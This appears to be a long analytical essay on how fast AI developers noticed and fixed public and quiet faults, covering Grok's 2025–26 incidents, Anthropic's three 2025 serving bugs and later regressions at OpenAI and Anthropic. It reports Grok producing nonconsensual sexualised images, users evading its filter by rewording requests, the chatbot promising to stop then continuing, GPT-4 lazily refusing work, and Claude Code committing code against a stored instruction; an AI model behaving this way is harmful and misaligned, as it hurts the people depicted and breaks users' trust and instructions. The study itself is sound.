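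On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that a user who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary got an explanation of the theory. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI said nothing to reporters for more than a day. Late on Thursday, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said the cause was an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. "PST". California is on daylight time in May, so this could mean either 3:15 or 4:15 a.m. local time.

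The replies stopped on Wednesday, so someone at xAI knew about the fault that day, a day before the company acknowledged it. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company promised more checks and began publishing Grok's prompts.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* traces the failure to code that staff changed on the night of 7 July. The code ran before the language model received a post, and the change unexpectedly added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Engineers later ran ablations, removing one part at a time to find the cause, and blamed three of the lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering,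 and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok would add more, and its additions became part of the context for its next reply.

xAI disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, which fits its figure of 16 hours of exposure. Newspapers that put the shutdown in the evening were not contradicting xAI, since 3:13 p.m. in California is 6:13 p.m. in New York.

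The 16 hours include time in which xAI already knew, since staff had seen the posts that morning. If they noticed by noon, the detection lag was at most 13 hours, and Grok kept posting for at least three hours and 13 minutes afterward. If they noticed at 8 a.m., the lag was nine hours and Grok kept posting for another seven. Part of the lag fell in the middle of the night in America, when fewer people there were awake to complain. The delay after xAI noticed is harder to excuse, because it could have turned the bot off without knowing the cause. When it did turn the bot off, it cited "increased abusive usage".

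xAI's technical staff monitor Grok, and the company also relies on feedback from X users. xAI did not say in its later account whether staff or users noticed the problem first. Its statement on the day suggests users did, because it described the action xAI had taken "since being made aware of the content". Bloomberg Government reported the statement within three hours of the shutdown.

The time of onset is also somewhat disputed. On 6 July, a day before the code change, xAI had uploaded a new prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, found in the public logs that xAI removed that line on the night of 8 July. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also connected the instruction with the antisemitic posts, but xAI's account does not list it as a cause.

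The timing favours xAI's explanation, because Saeedy dated the start of the antisemitic posts to 8 July, two days after the new prompt and hours after the code change. Some of the old instructions, including one telling Grok to be extremely skeptical, had also been in its public prompt since 16 May, and xAI did not blame those. But the line in the new prompt may still have made the fault worse, and somebody at xAI was worried enough about it to delete it that night. xAI could settle the question by publishing its ablation results. Until it does, 11 p.m. on 7 July is the best estimate of the onset, with a possible contributing change the day before.

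xAI said that it normally tests a new model before connecting it to Grok, then tests the whole system, including its prompt, against the kinds of people who use X. It did not say whether the 7 July update had gone through those tests. It deleted the old instructions, replayed the threads that had provoked the worst posts, and added new monitoring and release checks.

### Not knowing and not acting

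One way to tell whether a developer didn't know about a fault or knew and didn't act is to ask how much sooner it would have responded if a perfect monitor had alerted senior staff the moment the fault began. Such a monitor would probably have saved most of three weeks with Gemini's pictures, because Google switched the feature off within days of the uproar. It might have prevented most of Grok's night of posting in July 2025. It would have made much less difference with Grok's sexualised images.

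xAI had notice of those images long before December 2025. On 6 May, Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, reported that people were replying to women's photos with that request and that Grok was posting the women in bikinis or lingerie. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had spotted it. After the article, Grok began to refuse such requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. This suggests that somebody at xAI knew of the problem and had a way to reduce it.

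Safety teams at X had also repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which drew on documents and interviews with former employees. A CNN report carried by KEYT added that Musk had pushed back against guardrails and that xAI's small safety team lost several people in the weeks before the surge.

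Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, traces the start of the surge in a timeline that is openly hostile to xAI but takes most of its dates from named reports. Between 20 and 22 December, more users found that Grok would generate scantily clad people and then make the clothes transparent. On 24 December, Musk announced a tool for editing other people's pictures, and the trend spread rapidly in the last days of the month.

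Musk's first response, on 2 January, was a laughing emoji. The next day he warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. So he knew about the problem by 2 or 3 January at the latest, at most two weeks after it began. On 6 January Grok was still carrying out requests to put women in transparent bikinis, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 January xAI limited image tools on X to paying users, but the separate Grok app still generated pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X did not announce until 14 January that it had blocked all users, paying or not, from having the Grok account edit real people into revealing clothing, according to DW.

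The first restriction that covered everyone on X came 11 or 12 days after the developer became aware of the problem. The researcher Genevieve Oh measured Grok's output for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. At that rate, each day of delay allowed roughly 160,000 more.

It is unclear when xAI acknowledged the problem. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a January post from Grok's account on X saying that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". But the account publishes both staff statements and the chatbot's replies to users, and readers can't always tell them apart. When it posted xAI's explanation of the July incident, Willison credited the post to "@grok, presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". If the chatbot wrote the January post, the post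 isn't evidence that any employee had acknowledged the problem. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said in an interview quoted by PBS that Grok confirmed she did not consent to such pictures, promised to stop, and then made more. The safest date for xAI's acknowledgement is 14 January, if it requires a statement that a person at the company stands behind.

The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). This claim has some merit. Users rephrase their requests, and a filter that catches "remove her clothes" in May may miss "transparent bikini" in December, so staff could have believed that they had fixed the problem. Blocking abusive edits while allowing harmless ones is also harder than deleting a line from a prompt.

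This defence accounts for December much better than for the first half of January. xAI could have stopped the harm by switching off image editing on X while it built a good filter, just as Google had switched off all of Gemini's images of people. xAI had also acted quickly before, when it stopped Grok's "white genocide" replies within hours and when it disabled Grok's replies on X in July. While users were still making the images, it answered press enquiries with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Most likely, xAI knew the scale of the problem in January and was slow to act, though in December it may have been slow to see it.

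Several American states go further. In a lawsuit filed on 23 November 2026, Virginia's attorney general argued that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", and that restricting the tool to subscribers had only made the abuse profitable. Oregon sued the same day. New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint (Willis, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, 2026). It alleges that the companies ignored years of warnings from employees, testers and users, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's press release does not date the warnings. No court has yet ruled on these claims, but dated warnings could place the first signal well before May 2025. If Virginia is right, xAI chose the behaviour and had nothing to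 detect, so a detection lag is the wrong thing to measure.

### Why public faults surface quickly

The main reason is the number of people who see each bad answer. Suppose that one viewer in a thousand bothers to report a fault. If each decides independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of viewers. A private answer with one viewer has a 0.1% chance of producing a report. A public reply with 5,000 viewers has a 99.3% chance. The private fault would need to occur about 5,000 times, to different people, before a report became equally likely.

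Public replies are also easier to check. An engineer who doubts a report can follow a link to the faulty answer on X and see its date and the prompt, without first having to reproduce the fault. The replies that spread are also often so odd, as ChatGPT's praise for nonsense was, that even one is strong evidence of a fault.

Screenshots give some of these advantages to private products. A screenshot carries less information than a link, can be faked, and exists only if the user thought the answer was worth sharing. Gemini's pictures and Sydney's insults reached the public through screenshots.

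Publicity also affects how a company responds once it knows about a problem. India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene images, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, made what it called urgent contact on 5 January. Malaysia and Indonesia imposed bans on 11 January, three days before xAI introduced its broadest restriction. xAI probably would not have acted as soon without that pressure, since it had done little about earlier warnings.

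But attention can make a fault worse. Once people know that a chatbot will say something outrageous, some of them get it to do so, as happened with Tay. Will Stancil, an attorney whom X users targeted in July 2025, told Saeedy that Grok had written hundreds of posts about assaulting him and breaking into his home. Much of the damage from such a fault may happen after it goes viral and before it is contained.

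### What virality misses

Whether a failure spreads on social media depends on who sees it. In November 2022, a tester in India posted replies from Microsoft's Sydney chatbot on a Microsoft forum. The post had been there for three months when similar replies made headlines around the world. A developer that relies on social media to learn about faults will hear first about those that affect English-speaking people with large followings.

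Viral examples also don't show how common a fault is. Almost nobody asked the question that produced the rock-eating answer, but millions of people saw jokes about it. Measuring how often a fault occurs requires a sample of outputs that weren't chosen for being shocking. The nonprofit AI Forensics came closer to this when it analyzed 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2%, or roughly 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

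Its follow-up, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), put the share of images showing people in minimal clothing below 10% by 13–14 January. The fall had therefore begun by the time of xAI's announcement on the 14th, so the limit to paying users or some unannounced filter probably caused part of it. But only images made by the Grok account on X were affected. The separate app and website still produced far more explicit pictures, including full nudity, and on 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images of people it suspected were minors. Nine Reuters reporters later tried the chatbot after the new curbs, and it still made sexualised images when they warned that the subjects did not consent (LexisNexis, *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*). California's attorney general had meanwhile demanded that xAI stop (California Attorney General, *Attorney General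 Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

So xAI had done the most to contain the publicly visible part of the problem. Someone whose picture a stranger has altered in a private app may never find out, and if she does, she has good reasons not to post the altered version as proof.

Dull faults don't spread far either. On the morning of 19 August 2026, some users of Grok Lite began to receive paragraphs of meaningless text, including one who had only asked for a PDF. Complaints filled Grok's Reddit forum, but TechCrunch's reporters could not reproduce the fault and Grok's public account on X was unaffected, according to a Ukrainian account of their reporting, *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026). The next morning, the Grok account told users that this was a rare, temporary glitch and that xAI's status page showed no incidents. The American Bazaar's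 *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) presented the statement about the status page as xAI's own position, but the chatbot may only have read the page. If so, the public record contains no sign that anyone at xAI knew about the fault, even though gibberish is very easy to recognise.

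## Claude's three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Three bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure caused Claude to give bad answers in August and early September 2025, and the longest-lived bug went undiscovered for about four weeks. Most of these answers looked like the ordinary mistakes any language model makes, so they were harder for users to recognize as a malfunction than Grok Lite's gibberish. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, is unusually detailed for a company's account of its own failure, and readers can check parts of it against earlier status notices and users' complaints.

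Anthropic sells Claude through its own apps and API, Amazon Bedrock, and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each platform needs its own optimizations, and Anthropic aims for equally good answers from all of them. Each bug affected only some combinations of model, server and sales channel, so customers' experiences differed widely.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

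In August 2025 Anthropic was about to raise Claude Sonnet 4's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) to a million. It had configured some servers for the longer window, and on 5 August its routing software began sending some ordinary short requests to them. The longer window launched a week later, on 12 August, as Willison (2025) noted that day in *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*.

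Short requests got worse answers there, and Anthropic has not explained why. One plausible cause is rescaling the signals that mark each token's position in the text, which engineers often do to extend a context window. In some openly published models, this slightly worsens performance on short texts.

At first the bug affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers so that none gets too many. The change sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

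The load-balancing change on 29 August was apparently sound in itself. Moving traffic between servers is harmless if they all give equally good answers, but a routing bug introduced more than three weeks earlier had allowed short requests to reach servers that handled them badly. An engineer who checked what had changed on 29 August would therefore have found a change that looked harmless.

Most of the misrouted requests may have come in the last six days, from 29 August to 4 September. If traffic was steady, six days at an average of 3.2% would produce as many misrouted requests as the previous 24 days at 0.8%. Anthropic has not published the average for those six days, but it could easily have been above 3.2%, since the peak was 16%. If it was, an engineer who found and fixed the fault at any time in its first three weeks would have prevented more than half of the misrouted requests.

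Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, the follow-ups would probably go to the same server. Providers often do this because the server can reuse work it has already done on a conversation. Stickiness greatly affected who noticed the bug. If 0.8% of the messages in 1,000 conversations of 20 messages each went to the wrong servers, that would be 160 messages. Routing every message separately would scatter them over about 148 conversations, usually one in each. With perfectly sticky routing, they would make up every message in eight conversations, and the other 992 would be normal.

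Claude's routing was somewhere between these extremes. Users in the eight bad conversations out of 1,000 could reasonably conclude that Claude had become useless, and users in the other 992 could reasonably blame the complainers' prompting, because Claude was working well for them.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted was much lower, because one person working with a coding agent may send hundreds of messages. The 30% figure is a poor measure of how badly those people were affected. Anthropic did not publish how many bad answers each of them received, though the sticky routing suggests that many got several in a row.

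The bug was much rarer on the cloud services. On Bedrock, misrouting began on 12 August and peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's Vertex AI, it affected fewer than one request in 250,000, so a customer could have tested Claude carefully all month and found nothing wrong.

Anthropic deployed a fix to its routing software on 4 September and gave that date in its status notice as the end of the problem. But according to the postmortem, the rollout finished on 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI, and on 18 September on Bedrock. Some customers may therefore have been exposed to the bug for up to two weeks longer than the notice indicated, though probably less and less often.

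### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimization meant to speed up the models then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in that context. Some people who wrote to Claude in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but not the versions on Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic has not said what share of requests was affected.

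This fault was much easier to recognise than the misrouting. A program can count Thai characters in answers to English questions, and they are normally so rare that a handful of cases would be strong evidence of a bug. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

It may also explain why Anthropic dealt with the problem in Opus 4.1 within days. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a notice in which the company reported that responses to some Opus 4.1 requests were degraded from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Users might have seen lower intelligence, malformed responses or trouble with tools in Claude Code. The company blamed an update to its inference stack, the software that runs the models, and said it had undone the update. Anthropic has not explicitly linked this incident to the stray characters, but the dates and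 models match. If they are the same problem, Anthropic took at most 56.5 hours to detect it in Opus 4.1.

The other affected models took longer. When Anthropic published the notice at 17:02 UTC on 29 August, it had found the same problem in Opus 4 and was still rolling that model back. (The postmortem gives 28 August as the end date for both Opus models, which is hard to reconcile with this.) Anthropic marked the incident resolved at 02:12 UTC on 30 August.

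But Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted answers until 2 September, five days after the rollback of Opus 4.1, and its misrouting problem was about to reach its worst hour. Anyone who read the status page that Saturday would have thought Claude's problems were over. Once Opus 4.1 had failed, checking every model that had received the same update was an obvious precaution, and Anthropic has not explained why Sonnet 4 took so much longer to fix.

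### A compiler fault behind an old workaround

The hardest bug to diagnose affected how the software chooses each token. The software picks a token at random according to Claude's probabilities, but first discards very unlikely tokens using "top-p" sampling. This method keeps only enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999.

To choose a token, the software has to know which ones rank highest. Claude is too large for a single chip, so Anthropic splits each model across dozens of them. Ranking the tokens therefore requires combining numbers from different chips. To save time, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the highest-ranking tokens but can make mistakes among the least likely ones. Those mistakes should hardly matter, since the software would almost never choose such tokens.

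However, with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 95%, "Lyon" 1%, and other tokens 4% between them. If the software drops "Paris" after the model has computed these probabilities, it chooses from the remaining 5%, and the chance of "Lyon" rises from 1% to 20%.

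The bug was in XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs, and an earlier workaround had been hiding it. In December 2024, Anthropic found that Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which it should always pick that token. Engineers added the workaround and later traced the December problem to rounding.

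Claude computes its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to only two or three digits. The compiler can speed up the calculation by using more precise 32-bit numbers for some steps, but two steps that should produce the same highest probability may then produce different ones. In a simplified example, one step might compute the highest probability as 0.4012 while another rounds it to 0.4004. If the software then looks for tokens with a probability of at least 0.4012, it finds none, and the most likely token is dropped.

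On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed new sampling code that corrected this mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. Nobody at Anthropic knew that the workaround had also been preventing the approximate top-k fault from doing harm. Once the workaround was gone, the fault began to spoil answers.

Removing the workaround was reasonable given what the engineers knew, but conventional software testing should be good at catching this kind of error. It is easier to test for than a decline in Claude's prose, because ranking a list of numbers has one correct answer. A test could compare the approximate ranking with an exact one over many inputs.

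Such a test would have needed to run under realistic conditions. Anthropic's engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Even on TPUs, the fault depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Anthropic first saw the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. It later noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern and rolled that model back on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. The company then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version. This made the system slightly less efficient, but Anthropic had found that the slowdown was smaller than it once was. It also worked with the XLA team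 to repair the compiler.

### How long each bug lasted

The table lists each model separately, because engineers can know about a fault in one model while missing it in another. Most of the lags are measured to the date of the fix, so they are upper limits. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic affected by the stray characters or the top-k fault.

| Bug | Model | Onset | Fix | Detection lag |
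|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, complete by 18 September | Probably 24–30 days |
| Stray characters | Opus 4.1 | 25 August | 28 August | At most 2.4 days |
| Stray characters | Opus 4 | 25 August | 28–30 August | At most about 4 days |
| Stray characters | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | At most 8 days |
| Top-k fault | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 or 5 September | At most 11 days |
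| Top-k fault | Opus 3 (probable) | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | At most 18 days |
| Top-k fault | Sonnet 4 (possible) | 25 or 26 August | By 5 September | At most 11 days |

Anthropic gives inconsistent dates for the top-k fault. Its postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the deployment, and its status notice gives an end date one day later than the postmortem does. Time zone differences or a rollout that took several hours might explain this.

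The lower figure for misrouting is an inference. Anthropic began investigating in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent, but its notice of 29 August mentioned the two Opus models and not Sonnet 4. Anthropic would probably have included Sonnet 4 if it had already known about the fault, so it most likely found out later, at least 24 days after onset.

The date of the first signal is even less certain. According to Anthropic, some users began to report worse answers in early August. If those reports were the first signal, nearly all of the detection lag would be recognition lag. But the bug affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so many of the early reports probably had nothing to do with it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) found that complaints had come mainly since late August, when all three bugs were active.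 The Decoder's own development team also had trouble with Claude.

Anthropic did not publicly acknowledge the faults in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 until 00:15 UTC on 9 September, 35 days after misrouting began and at least three days after deploying the fixes. It had also announced the Opus 4.1 fault late, 39 hours after the rollback. Users therefore had no official warning while most of the damage was happening, and some must have looked for mistakes in their own code or prompts. In *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that people who had tried Claude that month and left unimpressed would never hear that it had been faulty.

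Anthropic's silence angered paying customers. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by a $200-a-month subscriber, accused the company of speaking up only after Sam Altman of OpenAI had drawn attention to a forum full of complaints about Claude Code. Altman's post may have hastened the announcement, but it probably did not prompt the repairs, which had begun a week earlier.

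### Why Anthropic took weeks to see it

Before releasing a change widely, Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, along with spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small "canary" group. The evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent might write a line with a syntax error, run the program, read the error message and correct the line. An evaluation that scores the finished program will record a success, but the user has still waited longer and may have watched the agent make a mistake it would not have made a week earlier.

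Anthropic now promises to run its evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the misrouting, which suggests that it wasn't doing so before. An evaluation that sends its questions straight to a correctly configured server can't reveal a routing error, however many questions it contains. Even if 500 questions had gone through the normal route in mid-August, only about four would have reached a wrong server, and Claude might have answered those four correctly.

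Because the bugs overlapped, the complaints were confusing and together looked like random variation. In the last week of August, one customer might get weak answers from Sonnet 4 because of misrouting, another might see Chinese characters from Opus 4.1, and a third might get a strange word choice from Haiku 3.5. Staff looking for a single cause would have found evidence against every candidate, since a routing error in Sonnet 4 can't explain bad answers from Haiku.

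Anthropic also blamed its privacy rules, which limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules kept engineers from examining some of the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Customers have good reason to want these rules, since many of them give Claude confidential code. But the rules explain only part of the delay, because software can count stray Thai characters or compare error rates between types of server without an engineer reading any conversations.

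Anthropic admitted that it knew online complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to its recent deployments. When complaints surged on 29 August, it did not immediately suspect the load-balancing change it had made that day. A chart showing the number of complaints each day and the date of every deployment might have been enough to make it suspect the change.

Such a chart would not have been conclusive, because Anthropic had made at least three relevant changes in five days. After the Opus rollback, staff may also have assumed that any new complaints were late reports of the fault they had just removed.

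They also had reason to be sceptical, since users regularly say that a model has got worse when it has not changed. In 2023 many people accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied any major change. After similar complaints about Claude in August 2024, Alex Albert of Anthropic wrote that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem. On 30 August 2025, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) called the Opus incident notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

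But in 2024 Albert could say that Anthropic had changed neither the model nor the pipeline that ran it, which was a strong reason to doubt that quality had fallen. In late August 2025 Anthropic had changed its pipeline several times within days, so the same number of complaints should have worried it much more.

### What Anthropic promised to change

Besides replacing approximate top-k and testing for unexpected characters, Anthropic made three broader commitments. It would keep improving its new evaluations, which could better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. It would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. It would also build tools for investigating user reports faster without weakening users' privacy. The company asked users to keep reporting problems through the bug command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps.

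Running evaluations in production is probably the most valuable of these, because it is the only one aimed directly at the bug that lasted longest. But a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would still have barely changed an average score over all Sonnet 4 traffic, so Anthropic would need separate scores for each type of server, and the postmortem doesn't mention any. Because routing is sticky, a test made of long conversations could also happen to run entirely on good servers.

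Anthropic's response to the failure of 29 August was weaker. It had admitted that it couldn't connect complaints with changes, but the tools it promised were for debugging individual reports. It did not commit to comparing the number of complaints over time with a list of deployments, or to treating a sudden rise as a reason to undo recent changes. It also did not promise to tell users about a suspected fault before fixing it, although it told The Decoder that it was working to communicate better with developers when problems arose.

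### Whether Anthropic lowered quality on purpose

Some users suspected that Anthropic was quietly saving computing capacity by giving people a worse model, perhaps a quantized one, whose weights are stored less precisely so that it needs less computing power. Claude Code had become very popular, capacity was short, and Anthropic had announced tighter usage limits that took effect on 28 August. One commenter on Hacker News was "100%" sure that the degradation was deliberate. In its notice of 9 September, Anthropic replied that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". The postmortem repeated the denial and also ruled out time of day and server load as reasons for reducing quality.

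The timing suggests that Anthropic did not reduce quality to cope with heavy demand. Misrouting began on 5 August, more than three weeks before the new limits, and the stray characters appeared three days before them. The worst hour was on Sunday 31 August, during a US holiday weekend. A deliberate reduction would be more likely on a working day, when more programmers are using the product.

The symptoms also fit the bugs better than they fit secret cost-cutting. Quantizing a model usually makes it somewhat less accurate, but is unlikely to put Thai greetings in English answers. Sending short requests to servers built for million-token requests has no obvious financial advantage. Other people could also dispute Anthropic's technical account, because the company had sent its demonstration of the compiler fault to the XLA engineers who developed the approximate top-k algorithm. In the end,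 Anthropic adopted a slightly more expensive method.

So the denial is probably true, but it covers less than it may seem to. Anthropic wrote in the Opus notice that it often makes changes to improve the efficiency and throughput of its models, while intending to keep quality the same. An optimization for speed caused the stray characters, and the approximate top-k operation was used to save time. Users who blamed the pressure to serve more people with the same hardware were partly right, since that pressure is a reason to make such changes and each one carries some risk. But they were most likely wrong to think that anyone had decided to accept worse answers.

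Anthropic went too far when it wrote that infrastructure bugs alone had caused the problems its users reported. In a blog post of 9 September, a user complained that Opus 4.1 had lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words and was still performing badly, although according to the postmortem the only bug affecting Opus 4.1 had ended on 28 August. In mid-September, vintagedave wrote in *Ask HN* that for two weeks Claude Code had ignored a stored instruction not to commit code without permission. Misrouting might have caused some of that trouble, since Anthropic did not finish correcting it on its own platform until 16 September.

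Other complaints may have come only from chance and lower expectations, since people who have just read that Claude is broken will notice its mistakes more. Or Anthropic may have missed another bug. Its evaluations had failed to detect the first three, so finding no fourth was weak evidence that there wasn't one.

Users trusted Anthropic's denials less when Claude Code deteriorated in the spring of 2026. The company again denied intentionally degrading its models, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by its response to their complaints.

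## Other quiet regressions, from lazy answers to coding agents

Quiet regressions at OpenAI, and later ones at Anthropic, have also tended to last for weeks, so the time it took to find Claude's routing bug was fairly typical. The causes have varied more. All three of the 2025 bugs were accidents in the serving infrastructure, but developers caused several of the faults below by deliberately changing a default setting, a prompt or a training reward without foreseeing how the change would affect users.

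| Case | Kind of change | Onset | Awareness, at the latest | End of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's "laziness" | New model; cause not public | 11 November 2023 or earlier | 8 December 2023 | February 2024, if the fix worked |
| ChatGPT's nonsense | Accidental fault | 20 February 2024 | 20 February 2024 | 21 February 2024 |
| Codex: switching languages | Accidental fault | Not public | 31 October 2025 | Early November 2025 (planned) |
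| Codex: start-up security measure | Deliberate, with an unforeseen effect | 1 October 2025 | 9 January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | Deliberate trade-off | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Accidental fault | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code: word limits | Deliberate, with an unforeseen effect | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
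| ChatGPT's goblins | Deliberate, with an unforeseen effect | November 2025 or earlier | March 2026 | Partial, April 2026 |

### GPT-4's lazy answers

In late 2023 many people complained that GPT-4 had started doing less than they asked. Digital Trends quoted a user who wrote on 28 November that the model refused to convert a file because it was too long, and wrote only the first three lines of a table. On 8 December (UTC), OpenAI (2023) replied on X that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", had not updated the model since 11 November, and was looking into a fix.

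If the version of 11 November introduced the fault, OpenAI acknowledged it 27 days later. The fault could be older, because The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported that users had been complaining for months, some since a model update that summer.

OpenAI's statement confused people, and one person asked how a model could behave differently if nobody had changed anything. In a second post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, OpenAI explained that the model had not altered itself. It said that only some prompts might be affected, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice the pattern. This explanation is sensible, because a lack of recent changes is good evidence against a new fault but doesn't rule out an old one that people are only now recognising.

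*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, published by the open-source coding tool Aider, describes a benchmark of 89 Python tasks designed to elicit comments such as "add logic here" in place of code. With Aider's usual format for edits, GPT-4 Turbo left such comments on 12 of the tasks and scored only 20% overall. When asked for edits in a different format, it left them on about a third as many tasks. The fault therefore depended heavily on how a request was worded, and an OpenAI evaluation that used a favourable format could have missed much of it.

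On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview version of GPT-4 Turbo to its API customers. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) said the release was intended to reduce "laziness", which is good evidence that the company had accepted the complaints. But a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, cited an Aider result suggesting that the new version was worse. By 5 February, Sam Altman was saying that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). That date, 12 weeks after the November update, is the best available for the end of the problem.

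OpenAI gave no cause in any of these statements, but it did say that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in personality and in their tendency to refuse. The laziness was most likely an unintended side effect of training.

### ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024

Two weeks after Altman's reassurance, ChatGPT began to give answers that started normally and then turned into meaningless strings of words. Gizmodo quoted a user who asked whether the chatbot was having a stroke. OpenAI's status notice *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) shows that the company announced an investigation at 23:40 UTC on 20 February and said seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. The notice dates the bug to the same day but gives no hour, so the detection lag was less than a day.

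The cause was an optimization that made the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic return wrong results on certain GPU configurations. As a result, the software chose slightly wrong numbers for the next tokens. Claude's top-k fault of 2025 also affected how the software chose tokens, but Anthropic may have needed up to 11 days to find it in Haiku 3.5. The main difference was that Claude's fault spoiled less of each answer and usually left the text readable.

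When the nonsense ended is less clear. OpenAI's status page now gives the time of the all-clear as 07:14 on 21 February, apparently in UTC, but Gizmodo reported it at the time as 11:14 a.m. Eastern, or 16:14 UTC. The two sources agree to the minute on the earlier notices. Gizmodo's time is probably right, since OpenAI could have reformatted its page in the years since. Most users may have been getting normal answers well before either time, because OpenAI had moved from fixing the problem to monitoring it by 00:59 UTC.

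### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around 15 September 2025, when the company launched GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's staff had not noticed Codex getting worse when they used it themselves, and the main product metrics showed no decline. The company still announced an investigation on 24 October, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported the Codex team's results a week later.

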